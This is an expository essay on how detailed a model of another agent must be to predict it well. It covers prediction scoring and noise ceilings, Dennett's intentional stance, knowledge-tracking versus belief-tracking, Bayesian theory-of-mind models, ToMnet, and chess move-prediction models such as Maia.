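# How detailed a model of another agent must be to predict it well

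## What it means to model another agent, and how predictions are scored

An agent that acts among other agents needs some model of them to predict what they will do. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of the methods that artificial agents use, defines a model broadly as a function that takes in some of the history of an interaction and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action or current goal. Computer scientists often call this an opponent model, a name left over from chess programs, even when the other agent is a partner. The agent that predicts is the modeller, and the agent it predicts is the target.

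That definition doesn't specify how much of the target the function has to represent. Suppose a customer tells an online shop that her £50 headphones arrived with a dead left speaker, and the shop's AI assistant has to guess whether she will keep them in return for a £20 refund. A crude model might use only the fact that 60% of customers who get this offer accept it. A medium model gives her a goal and a belief. She wants working headphones for a flight on Friday and thinks the shop owes her the full price, so she will probably see £20 as a brush-off. A detailed model imitates this particular woman more closely, using her old emails, her orders and two earlier complaints. It might predict that she will refuse the offer, wait a day, ask for a manager and settle for £35, partly because she expects any first offer to be low.

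The imitation takes far more work to build than the number, and it may not be useful enough to justify that work. She might refuse for a reason that appears in none of her old emails. Or the shop's rules might permit only two offers, so most of what the imitation predicts about her would not affect what the assistant does.

### Four things "more detail" can mean

The three models of the customer differ in several ways at once, so "detail" is ambiguous. Fidelity, meaning how much of the target a model represents, has at least four parts that can vary separately.

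One part of a model's detail is how richly it represents the other agent's inner states. A model can include only habits (the agent turns down offers under £25), or it can add goals, then beliefs, then the procedure by which the agent reasons from beliefs to a choice. Very few models include the physical mechanism. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) point out in *Machine Theory of Mind* that people predict strangers quite well without estimating their neural activity. On their account, understanding another agent is measured by how useful the model is for prediction and planning, whether or not it closely matches the agent's internal mechanism.

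Individuation is a separate property of a model, namely whether it describes everyone, a group, or one person. Rabinowitz and colleagues built this distinction into ToMnet, a neural network that predicts how simple simulated agents will move around a grid, based on their past behaviour. Its learned weights encode what the agents in its training set have in common, which the researchers call a general theory of mind. From a few episodes of a new agent's behaviour, the network then forms a compact summary of what sets that agent apart, which they call an agent-specific theory of mind. These correspond to a prior and a posterior in statistics. Digital twins attempt to take individuation as far as possible, using language models that are given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would.

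Coverage is the range of situations in which the model gives a usable prediction. An excellent record of how the customer handles refunds could still be no help in predicting whether she will recommend the shop to a friend.

Models also differ in nesting depth, the number of layers of "she thinks that I think" they include. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) numbers these levels from minus one, where an agent considers only its own policy (its rule for choosing actions). At level zero, it also considers its partner's policy. At level one, it also considers the partner's beliefs about the agent's policy. The assistant is at level one once it allows for a customer who expects low first offers.

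A model can have some of these four parts without the others. A log of one customer's last fifty replies is specific to that customer but contains no inner states. The rational buyer in an economics textbook has goals, beliefs and a reasoning procedure, but doesn't represent any particular person. So an experiment in which "more detail" didn't help has usually tested only one of the four parts.

### Sally, Anne and models with no mind in them

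Theory of mind is psychologists' term for predicting an agent by attributing beliefs, knowledge and goals to it. Its best-known test, the false-belief test, dates from the 1980s. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to a box. The person being tested must say where Sally will look for the ball when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because she believes the ball is there. Children under four typically answer that she will look in the box, and non-human primates struggle with versions adapted for them. *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources* (Quillien and Taylor-Davies, 2026) notes some contrary findings for both.

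The test works because it separates what the modeller knows from what the target believes. Quillien and Taylor-Davies describe an intermediate case, in which the modeller tracks only whether Sally knows where the ball is, not where she thinks it is. This modeller would recognise that Sally no longer knows the ball's location and predict that she might look anywhere. That prediction is better than confidently predicting the box, but worse than predicting the basket.

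A working model of another agent can be as simple as a set of frequencies. The classic example is fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which each player in a repeated game predicts the other's next action from how often the other has taken each action so far. If the opponent has played "left" in 70 of 100 rounds, the model predicts "left" with probability 0.7. An obvious improvement is to condition the frequencies on what has just happened, but Albrecht and Stone explain that it is hard to choose what to condition on. Conditioning on too little makes the predictions unreliable, while conditioning on too much slows learning, because a model that uses the last *n* observations, each with *m* possible values, may need *mⁿ* separate distributions. For ten observations with four possible values each, that is more than a million.

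Sally's case shows why the choice matters. Suppose an observer has watched her fetch the ball twenty times, always from where she had left it, with nobody interfering. "She goes to where the ball is" and "she goes to where she last saw the ball" fit this record equally well, and more fetches of the same kind wouldn't show which is right. The two rules give different predictions only once Anne moves the ball without Sally seeing. A modeller that treats Sally as someone who forms beliefs from what she sees can predict that she will go to where she last saw it.

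The main argument for attributing mental states to an agent is that they help predict what it will do in new situations. Frequencies describe only situations that have already occurred. If the modeller assumes instead that the target is pursuing some goal, it can estimate the goal from past actions and work out what the target would do somewhere new. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* treats beliefs, intentions and goals as the most natural abstractions for predicting an agent in novel situations, and examines how reliable such predictions can be. This approach assumes that the target is rational. If a customer refuses £20 because she is tired and cross, a modeller that explains every refusal by a goal will draw the wrong conclusion.

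Variations on the Sally-Anne story became the standard test of theory of mind in language models too. In 2024 Wagner and colleagues reported that slight changes to the task still often made models fail. They also objected that the tests make it obvious that the question is about someone's beliefs, and so don't show whether a model can tell when it needs to consider beliefs. Newer tests require models to act. In one from Prolific (2026), a company that recruits research participants, the system has to bring about particular beliefs in other agents through its actions, without persuading them verbally, and GPT-5 outperformed the human comparison group. Current systems can thus attribute beliefs to others. Whether this lets them predict particular people accurately is a separate question, and the answer depends on how predictions are scored.

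### Four scores

The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of predictions that exactly match what the target did. It suits yes-or-no choices and multiple-choice questions, but it means little without a baseline. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. Random guessing matched 35% of the answers. Predicting the sample's most common answer for every person, which requires no information about the individual, matched 59.3%.

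For numerical scales a near miss should count for something, so researchers use one minus the mean absolute error over the range:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between prediction and answer) ÷ (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

On a 1-to-7 scale, a prediction of 6 for a person who answers 5 is off by one point out of a possible six, so it scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. For a yes-or-no question, the average score is the share of predictions that are correct. The measure is generous even to uninformed predictions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) applied it to a large set of survey and experimental outcomes and found that uniformly random answers averaged 0.629. A language model given the same prompt for every respondent, with no information about any of them, averaged 0.734.

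Correlation across people measures whether those who gave higher answers also received higher predictions. It runs from −1 to 1 and ignores the overall level, so it can differ greatly from accuracy. In an invented example, five customers rate the fairness of the £20 offer from 1 to 7, and two models predict their ratings.

| Customer | Actual rating | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 4 | 5 |
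| Ben | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Chloe | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Dev | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Ed | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| **Accuracy** | | **0.933** | **0.667** |
| **Correlation across people** | | **0** | **1** |

Model A predicts a 4 for everyone. It misses Ana and Ed by one point each, so its average error is 0.4 on a range of 6 and its accuracy is 0.933. Its correlation is undefined because its predictions never vary, but Peng and colleagues enter such cases as zero, which is sensible because the predictions don't distinguish between customers. Model B ranks all five customers correctly but predicts each rating two points too high, so its accuracy is 0.667. Uniformly random ratings would score about 0.705 on average for these five people, so Model B is less accurate than chance despite its perfect ranking.

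Which model is better depends on what the shop wants. Model A predicts the average rating exactly. If the shop has time to phone only its least happy customer, it can use Model B to choose Ana, but Model A gives it no basis for choosing anyone.

"Correlation" can also mean a correlation across questions, computed for one person at a time, which tends to overstate how well a model predicts individuals. For example, nearly everyone agrees that a shop should replace faulty goods, and nearly everyone disagrees that customers should pay for the postage. A model that gives these typical answers for everyone will correlate well with each person's answers without capturing any differences between people. Researchers may also score the group as a whole, by comparing the spread of predicted answers with the real spread. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human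 Behavior Simulation*, tested eleven language models and found that reliability for individuals and reliability for the population can move in opposite directions.

The last score is the modeller's lost payoff. In *Minimal Mental Models*, Pynadath and Marsella (2007) calculate it as the payoff the modeller can expect if it plans with the right model of the target, minus the payoff it can expect if it plans with the wrong model while the target stays the same. In the refund example, the shop pays £20 if the customer accepts the small offer, and £50 plus £10 of staff time if she refuses. If she accepts with probability *p*, trying the small offer costs 60 − 40*p* pounds on average. Offering the full refund at once costs £50, so the small offer is worth trying whenever *p* is above 0.25.

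If the assistant estimates *p* at 0.9 when the true value is 0.6, it makes the small offer. It would have done the same had it known the true value, so the error of 0.3 costs nothing. If it estimates *p* at 0.3 when the true value is 0.2, it makes the small offer when it should not have, and loses £2 on average. The second error is smaller, but it loses money because the decision changes at a value of *p* between the estimate and the truth.

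### The noise ceiling

People do not always answer the same question the same way twice, because they misread it, have no settled opinion, or change their minds. The noise ceiling is the best accuracy any model could reach given the target's inconsistency. A low score can therefore reflect a bad model or an unpredictable target. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) gives this caution about its own correlations between people and their digital twins.

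The usual way to estimate the ceiling is to ask people the same questions again after a few weeks and measure how consistently they answer. Many studies then divide the model's accuracy by this test-retest consistency. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,058 Americans. The participants matched their own earlier answers with 81.72% accuracy, digital twins scored 71.72%, and the ratio, averaged over 17 tasks, was 87.67%.

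That sounds close to perfect. But random guessing scored 59.17% on the same tasks, and dividing that by 81.72 gives 72%. The ratio has a ceiling built in and no floor. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, put in both:

completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the model) ÷ (error of the naive rule − lowest achievable error)

The twins' figures give a completeness of about 56% if random guessing is the naive rule and the retest stands in for the best achievable accuracy. A more demanding naive rule, such as always guessing the most common answer, would usually lower that figure. Fudenberg and colleagues want such a measure because raw accuracy means different things in different fields. An accuracy of 55% is very good for predicting whether a stock will go up but very poor for predicting the movement of the Earth.

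Retest consistency is also an imperfect estimate of the ceiling on a model's score. If a customer accepts a certain offer 80% of the time, at random, two of her answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, yet a model that always predicts "accept" is right 80% of the time. The retest compares one noisy answer with another, whereas a model can predict the steady tendency behind both. For correlations, the standard correction comes from classical test theory, where the ceiling is the square root of the reliability. If answers correlate at 0.64 on retest, a perfect model's predictions can correlate with them at 0.80. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses that rule for neural networks that predict how people rate images. A model can therefore score above "100% of human consistency" without contradiction.

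The lowest achievable error in Fudenberg and colleagues' formula depends on what the modeller can observe. They estimate it by finding the best single prediction for each distinct combination of observed features. By their formula, a leading economic model of how people value lotteries is 95% complete, and the best model they tried of how people imitate random coin flips is 24% complete. A better rule using the same features could therefore barely improve the lottery predictions, and any large improvement would require new information about the person or the situation. The coin-flip predictions could improve a great deal using data the modeller already has.

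### Three views

Researchers disagree about how detailed a model of another agent should be, and they hold roughly three views. The first is that a rough summary of what the target knows or usually does captures most of what can be predicted, and a richer model adds too little to justify the extra effort. The second is that good prediction needs detailed models, learned from the behaviour of many agents and then fitted to the target. The third is that the right level of detail depends on the decision the modeller faces, so it should distinguish between possible targets only where the distinction would change its own payoff.

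## The view that simple models are enough

### Predicting without the mechanism

People routinely predict one another's behaviour while knowing almost nothing about each other's brains. Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, explained this success by distinguishing three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, the modeller works out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, the modeller ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, the modeller treats the target as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will act on them.

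The intentional stance needs very little data about the target. Dennett's rule is to assume that a person believes every truth that bears on their interests and that they have had a chance to learn. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie or a trick of the light. Dennett guesses that the rule covers more than nine-tenths of a person's beliefs.

To show how much detail this saves, Dennett imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer her phone. The caller, whom she calls "dear", is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will pull up within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among much else, the braking that prevents a crash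 at a junction five miles away.

Even when the physical calculation is possible, it can take too much computation. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) describes a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one simple rule. Anyone could predict the grid perfectly by applying the rule to a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps. Someone who realised that the grid was playing chess could instead predict its next move by working out the best one, and accept an occasional error. Dennett estimates that in ordinary chess this approach usually rules out about 90% of the legal moves.

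He also describes two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a noisy series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so Brown makes fewer errors but takes much longer to work out each bet. Suppose Jones is right 75% of the time and makes 100 even-money £1 bets in a day, while Brown is right 95% of the time but has time for only 30. Jones gains £50 and Brown gains £27.

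Dennett accepts that the intentional stance can't predict a stock trader's exact trades or a politician's exact words, and that it doesn't make clear what people who deceive themselves believe. His argument also concerns only detail about the target's mechanism. A modeller can often do without that detail but may still need facts about the individual. The human in the contest, for example, relied on an overheard phone call.

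### Tracking what the target knows

Dennett's modeller still attributes beliefs. Quillien and Taylor-Davies argue that a modeller with limited resources can often do without beliefs too, and track only which facts the target knows, because the modeller already has its own picture of the world and most of the target's picture is the same. Their argument fits a wider view among philosophers and psychologists that sensitivity to what others know came before the attribution of beliefs, both in evolution and in child development (summarised in Foster 2026, *The Pluralistic Evolution of Mindreading*).

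Quillien and Taylor-Davies test the idea in a simulated game in which an observer models an actor. The actor faces three closed boxes.

1. An item goes into a box chosen at random, called *B*. The actor either sees this happen (*A* = 1) or doesn't (*A* = 0).
2. Sometimes the item then moves to another randomly chosen box without the actor seeing (*D* = 1). The new box can turn out to be the old one. The item's final location is *S*.
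3. The actor picks a box, and wins a reward if the item is there. An actor that saw the item hidden goes back to box *B* about 91% of the time. An actor that didn't see it picks at random.

The observer sees all of this and has to predict the actor's choice, *Y*. *B* is the content of the actor's belief, if it has one. *A* and *D* together determine whether the actor knows where the item is. It knows if it saw the item hidden and nobody has moved it since.

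An observer with limited resources can't use everything it sees. It compresses *A*, *D* and *B*, known together as *X*, into a summary, *Z*, and predicts from *Z* and *S*. It gets *S* for free, because it keeps track of the item for its own purposes anyway. (It may want the item itself.) Quillien and Taylor-Davies then calculate which summary is best:

maximise I(*Y*; *Z* | *S*), subject to I(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *C*

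Here I stands for mutual information, the amount that learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The first expression, which equals I(*Y*; *Z*, *S*) − I(*Y*; *S*), measures how much the summary improves the prediction for an observer who already knows where the item is. The second measures how much of the input the summary keeps, up to a maximum of *C*, the observer's capacity. This method is called the information bottleneck. Evolution or learning is assumed to have already found something close to the best summary, so the observer doesn't do the calculation itself.

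*B* is usually redundant. If nobody has moved the item, "the actor thinks it is in box 3" repeats what the observer already knows, whereas whether the actor saw it go in is new information.

Quillien and Taylor-Davies give formulas for the game that can be used to calculate how many fewer bits a simpler summary uses. In their main example, the actor sees the item hidden with probability 0.2, and the item moves with probability 0.05. A summary that records only "knows" or "doesn't know" uses 0.70 bits and improves the prediction by 0.163 bits. A summary that records the actor's belief whenever it has one uses 1.04 bits and improves the prediction by 0.174 bits. Recording beliefs therefore uses about 48% more bits and adds about 6% to the improvement in prediction.

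A third summary does better than both. It records "knows" or "doesn't know" by default, and notes the content of a belief only when someone has moved the item without the actor seeing. This uses 0.80 bits and gains the full 0.174. Quillien and Taylor-Davies found that observers with plenty of capacity come close to using this summary when unseen moves are rare. Adults may do something similar. They answer questions about what a person knows at least as fast as questions about what the person believes, which would be odd if they worked out the belief first and then checked whether it was true.

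### Three observers and four situations

Quillien and Taylor-Davies compared observers with capacities of 0, 0.5 and 1 bit. The 0-bit observer can't extract anything about the actor, so it always predicts 44% for the box that holds the item and 28% for each of the others. The 0.5-bit observer can track, somewhat unreliably, whether the actor knows where the item is. The 1-bit observer can record the actor's beliefs when they matter.

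| Situation | Share of cases | What the actor does | Capacity 0 | Capacity 0.5 | Capacity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 19% | Usually goes to the item | Right, but unsure | Right, and surer | Right, and surest |
| Ignorance | 80% | Picks at random | Leans towards the item | Right | Right |
| False belief | 0.67% | Usually goes where it last saw the item | Leans towards the item | Almost no preference | Right |
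| Accidentally true belief | 0.33% | Usually goes to the item | Right, but unsure | Almost no preference | Right |

In the last row, someone takes the item out of its box while the actor isn't looking, then puts it back in the same box. The actor's belief is true, but only by luck, which philosophers call a Gettier case. The middle observer stops treating the actor as knowing where the item is once it moves, and doesn't start again when the item returns. It gives each box a probability of about a third. The observer with no capacity gives the right box 44%, so the middle observer's extra processing makes its prediction worse in this case.

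Like the middle observer, chimpanzees and rhesus macaques can predict an agent who knows where the food is, but not one whose belief has become true by luck. Young children resemble the middle observer less closely, because they tend to expect Sally to look where the ball really is, while the observer has only a slight bias that way.

These failures reduce accuracy only slightly because they are rare. The actor has a false belief only if it sees the item hidden, the item moves, and the item lands in a different box. The probability of all three is 0.2 × 0.05 × 2/3, or 1 in 150, so 3,000 predictions would include about 20 false beliefs. An observer that tracks beliefs would guess about 18 of those choices correctly, and one that picks a box at random would guess about 7. Ignoring false beliefs means about 11 fewer correct guesses in 3,000.

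That average gives every mistake equal weight. It would be misleading if the 1 case in 150 were the one with the worst consequences, or if an opponent could create it on purpose.

### When a fuller model predicts worse

The argument so far is that simple models need little computation and lose little accuracy. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, found that they can also be more accurate than detailed ones. They recruited 122 people online to steer a figure through six small mazes, and collected 687 complete paths. Each person navigated under three conditions. In one, they could see the whole maze and their exit. In another, they could see four exits but didn't know which was theirs until they had a direct view of it. In the third, they could see their exit, but only the part of the maze within three squares of the figure.

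Pöppel and Kopp then used several Bayesian models to predict each person's next step. Each model weights a set of possible goals and beliefs using the observations so far, then averages their predictions. The full model covers 192 combinations of four goals, 24 arrangements of the exits that the person might have in mind, and two possibilities for the layout (the person knows it, or assumes that unseen squares are open). The simplest model assumes that the person's beliefs are all true, which leaves only the four goals. Two other simple models each drop half of that assumption, one by allowing for ignorance of the exits and the other by allowing for ignorance of the layout.

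The last model switches between the simple ones. It starts with the simplest and adds up how surprising each step is. When the total passes a threshold, it switches to whichever simple model best fits the path so far. The scores below are the negative logarithm of the probability that each model gave to a person's steps, averaged over paths, so lower is better.

| Model | Everything visible | Exits unknown | Layout unknown | All paths |
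|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 29.1 | 48.9 | 53.1 | 43.7 |
| Assumes true beliefs | 13.8 | 75.4 | 54.6 | 47.8 |
| Allows ignorance of exits | 33.0 | 50.9 | 63.3 | 49.0 |
| Allows ignorance of layout | 22.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 | 45.6 |
| Switching | 13.1 | 48.8 | 40.9 | 34.2 |

In two of the three conditions, the simple model with the right assumptions clearly beat the full model. In the third, where people didn't know which exit was theirs, the matching simple model predicted better on 58% of paths, but its failures were larger, so its average score was slightly worse. Using any one simple model for all three conditions was worse overall than using the full model. Switching between simple models had the best overall average score and took 2.6 milliseconds on average, compared with 33 for the full model. Scores varied a lot from path to path, but switching did at least as well as the full model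 on 85% of paths.

The full model did badly because it spread its probability over too many possibilities. Pöppel and Kopp (2018) write in *Satisficing Models of Bayesian Theory of Mind* that having more equally likely alternatives lowers the probabilities overall. Suppose someone at a crossroads turns left, towards their exit. A model that assumes they are heading for that exit might give the turn a probability of 0.9, for a penalty of 0.11. A model that still treats all four directions as equally likely gives it 0.25, for a penalty of 1.39. The second model will rarely be badly wrong, but it receives the larger penalty at every step until it can rule out some of the possibilities.

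A richer model doesn't have to be this slow to rule out combinations of beliefs, so the comparison is partly unfair. The full model includes the simplest model's assumptions as one of its 48 combinations. If it had given that combination a starting weight of 1/48 and updated all the combinations together after every step, its score could never have been more than ln 48, or about 3.9 points, worse than the simplest model's. When everything was visible, its score was 15.3 points worse. Much of that gap comes from how Pöppel and Kopp built the full model. It updates its estimate of where the person thinks the exits are only when an exit comes into view, so it learns little from watching someone walk steadily towards one corner. A better-built full model would probably have lost by much less, though it would still have been slow to run.

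Detail can also do harm through overfitting, when a flexible model fits accidents in a small sample as if they were regularities. Pöppel and Kopp's study doesn't test this, but the customer who accepts a certain offer 80% of the time, at random, can illustrate it. Suppose a detailed model treats each weekday separately and has only one past response from her for each. If it predicts that she will repeat that weekday's response, it will be right only 68% of the time, while a model that always predicts "accept" will be right 80% of the time. More data would shrink the gap, but the extra detail could never help, because the weekday makes no difference to her response.

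The switching model begins by assuming that the other person knows whatever the modeller knows. Adults often make the same assumption in conversation. In the doctoral thesis *Robust, Efficient, Dynamic Theory of Mind*, Roth (2024) draws on four studies to argue that people reason about other minds selectively and incompletely, and that they save effort with stereotypes and other shortcuts.

### What the view depends on

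An obvious objection is that these tasks are tiny, with only three boxes or four exits. The simulated observers have summaries tuned to the exact odds, and everybody wants the same thing. Real people have several goals at once and misperceive things in ways no observer sees.

Simple models can still suit a larger world, however, because it contains more possible beliefs and copying them takes more capacity. With five boxes instead of three, the best summary jumps from two states to seven as capacity grows. The seven states are ignorance, knowledge and five separate beliefs. Quillien and Taylor-Davies also expect the same simplification to apply beyond facts. For example, Alice can assume that Bob's concept of an apple is the same as hers instead of modeling his separately.

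The way the game treats ignorance is a more serious problem. In 80% of cases, the actor hasn't seen the item and picks a box at random, so no further detail about the actor could improve those predictions. Real people who lack a fact still have habits, hunches and partial knowledge. Quillien and Taylor-Davies give the example of someone who doesn't know whether a reward is in box A or box B, but does know that it isn't in C. A modeller that records only "doesn't know" would expect that person to try any of the three.

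The view also depends on the modeller and the target sharing most of their beliefs about the world. Quillien and Taylor-Davies tested this in a second set of simulations, in which the observer had to use some of its capacity to find out where the item was. The strategy of tracking only knowledge disappeared. Observers with little capacity instead made weaker versions of the ideal predictions, and they handled false beliefs as well as knowledge.

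Sharing also fails when false beliefs are common. If the actor saw the item hidden 80% of the time and the item moved half the time, false beliefs would arise in 0.8 × 0.5 × 2/3 of cases, or about 27%. When both probabilities are high, the best policies represent beliefs. In the mazes, when people didn't know which exit was theirs, the model that assumed true beliefs scored 75.4, against 48.9 for the full model (lower is better).

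The shop's assistant could be in either position. If none of the customer's beliefs about what she paid, what broke and what the shop's rules allow conflict with its own, it only has to track which of those facts she hasn't heard. But she may have read on a forum that the shop always doubles its second offer. A model that records only that she doesn't know the rules wouldn't include her reason for refusing the £20.

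## The view that good prediction needs detailed, learned models

A modeller that assumes the customer is rational can make sense of her refusal only with information about what she read on the forum, but one trained on thousands of past refund chats could predict the refusal without it. If many customers turn down a first offer and accept a second, the trained modeller will learn to predict this, even if nobody at the shop knows why they do it. Examples like this support the case for detailed, learned models, because real agents depart from rationality in regular ways, and a model fitted to enough of their behaviour can pick up those regularities without explaining them.

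### Learning to model agents from scratch

ToMnet, which Google's AI lab DeepMind built in 2018, was an early demonstration. Most earlier systems assumed that the target was a more or less rational planner and worked backwards from its actions to its goals. Rabinowitz and colleagues built in no such assumption. Their network has three parts:

1. The character network takes records of the target's past episodes, turns each into a list of numbers, and adds the lists together. The total describes what this agent is generally like.
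2. The mental-state network combines that description with what the target has done so far in the current episode. It produces another list of numbers, which stands for the target's present state of mind.
3. The prediction network takes both lists and the current layout of the grid. It gives a probability for each possible next step, and also predicts which object the target will end up taking and which squares it will pass through.

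Rabinowitz and colleagues trained all three parts together to make accurate predictions, without specifying what the numbers should represent. In one experiment, most of the simulated agents had a favourite object, but a fifth of them were heavily penalised for every step and so usually took whatever was closest. ToMnet could distinguish the two kinds of agent from one past episode. If an agent had gone out of its way to reach a distant object, the network predicted that it would seek that object again from anywhere on the grid, whereas if the agent had taken the nearest object, the network mostly predicted that it would take the nearest one again.

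Another experiment was a version of the Sally-Anne test. The target had to step on a marked square before it could go back for its favourite object, and it could see only two squares in each direction. Sometimes the objects swapped places just as it reached the marked square. If the swap happened out of its sight, the target headed back to where the object used to be. ToMnet had access to the whole grid, including the swap, and still predicted that the target would go back there. The result was much the same when the training data contained no swaps. Presumably the network learned from ordinary episodes that an agent's next step depends on what the agent has seen.

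ToMnet wrongly predicted that swaps an agent could not see would have some effect on the agent's next step. It could also predict agents' beliefs, but only after training on the agents' own reports of those beliefs, which someone modelling real people would seldom have. And although the agents in the tests were new to the network, they came from the same simulated populations as the ones it was trained on, so the tests were easier than predicting human beings would be.

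### Why strong chess engines predict people badly

Chess should suit an idealised model unusually well. Both players can see the whole board, so neither should have a false belief about where the pieces are, and nearly everyone wants to win. Dennett would advise working out the best move and predicting that, and chess engines find good moves far more reliably than any person.

McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tried this on games from Lichess, a free online chess site. They sorted players into nine bands by skill rating and took 10,000 games from each band. They left out the first five moves by each side, which players often memorize, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left. Stockfish, a leading engine, chose the same move as the human between 33% and 41% of the time, depending on how far ahead it searched. Leela, an engine that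 learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46% of the time.

These scores are far above chance, since a random guess among 20 legal moves would be right 5% of the time. Dennett's estimate implies a score of 50%, because ruling out 90% of 20 moves leaves two to guess between. The engines came close to that, but they still mispredicted more than half of the moves.

Weakening a chess engine until it plays as badly as a person doesn't make its moves more human. Chess sites weaken engines for beginners by limiting how far ahead the engine searches. The weakened engine may lose as often as a beginner does, but it makes different mistakes. Among versions of Stockfish, the strongest were the best at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including weak ones.

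McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues also built a model, Maia, which uses the same kind of neural network as Leela but was trained to predict the next human move instead of the best one. They trained nine versions, one for each rating band, on 12 million games each. The best version matched 52.9% of moves. Each version was most accurate for players rated close to those it was trained on. Maia's lowest score, 46%, came when the version trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players, and it equalled Leela's highest. Maia also predicted blunders better than Leela did, so people's mistakes are partly predictable too.

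Most of Maia's advantage seems to come from learning how people play in general. The versions for the weakest and strongest rating bands chose the same move 65% of the time, more often than any version of Maia agreed with any engine. Knowing the player's rating improves the predictions further, but by less.

### From players in general to one player

The next step is to fit the model to one person. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, expected this to add little. For each of 400 players, they took the version of Maia trained on 1900-rated players and trained it further on that player's games. On average, the personal models correctly predicted 4 to 5 percentage points more of their player's moves than the best ordinary Maia did. The gain depended heavily on how many games the player had played.

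| Games by the player | Maia for the nearest rating | Maia fine-tuned on the player |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, the personal model was worse than the general one, probably because of overfitting. Few people have played enough games to avoid this. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that playing 5,000 games takes about 1,000 hours, and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many.

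The personal models were much better at recognising their players than at predicting them. Given 100 games by one of the 400 players, with the openings removed, McIlroy-Young and colleagues could identify the player 95% of the time by checking which personal model matched the most moves. A small advantage on each move is enough, because 100 games contain roughly 4,000 moves by the player. A model that is right 55% of the time will match about 200 more of them than one that is right 50% of the time. If the moves are independent, that gap is more than six standard deviations. A model can therefore capture enough of what is distinctive about a player to identify them, and still mispredict more than 40% of their moves.

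Tang and colleagues reduced the data requirement to 20 games. Like ToMnet, their system, Maia4All, first learns how individuals differ and then uses this to model a new player. It starts from Maia-2, a single network that covers all ratings, and trains it further on a set of players with long histories, giving each a list of numbers that describes their play. For a new player, another network finds the known players who are most similar and averages their lists. The system then adjusts that average to fit the new player's games, without changing the rest of the network.

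With 20 games from each new player, accuracy rose from about 51.5% to 53.2%. With 500 games it was 53.7%, so 25 times as much data added only about half a point. Tang and colleagues also tried adjusting the whole network for each player. With 20 games, this did slightly worse than adjusting only the description, but with 500 it did slightly better.

Improving the general model has helped at least as much. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which treats each square of the board as a separate unit of input. Maia-3 matched 57.1% of moves on a test where Maia-2 matched 52.0%. This gain of about 5 percentage points is as large as the gain from fine-tuning the original Maia on 40,000 games by one person, although Maia-3 uses only the two players' ratings and nothing about their past games. Part of the improvement probably comes from earlier moves in the same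 game, which can reveal a player's plan. Maia-3 uses the previous seven positions, while Maia-2 uses none. Using 31 previous positions instead of seven made no significant difference.

It is hard to say how much room for improvement remains. Tang and colleagues note that the same player won't always choose the same move in the same position, so the noise ceiling is far below 100%. The usual way to estimate that ceiling is to ask the same question twice, which hardly works in chess because positions rarely recur. By the fifteenth move of each side, only 0.02% of the positions in McIlroy-Young and colleagues' tests had appeared in the player's training games. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) objects that move matching ignores the natural variability of human decisions. Under move matching, a model that correctly gives two moves a 50% chance each will be scored wrong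 half the time.

### What the clock adds

Some useful details are about the player's circumstances. The Maia models don't use the clock, and their training and test data exclude moves made in time trouble. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two nearly identical networks on games that included time trouble. One received the game's time limits, both players' remaining time and the time they had spent on recent moves, while the other received only the board and the ratings.

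Including the clock raised the model's accuracy by only 0.7 points overall, from 55.5% to 56.2%, but by 2.4 points when players had less than 5% of their time left. It also made the predicted mistakes more realistic. People play much worse in severe time trouble. Without the clock, the model couldn't distinguish that play from play with plenty of time, so it learned an average of the two. As a result, it played too well in severe time trouble and slightly too badly when there was plenty of time.

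To check that the clock itself was responsible, Dziwniel and Lu changed only the timing information the model received for each position. In positions where players were almost out of time, the players blundered on 11.6% of moves. The model blundered on 11.4% when given the true clock and on 9.0% when given a false one that showed plenty of time.

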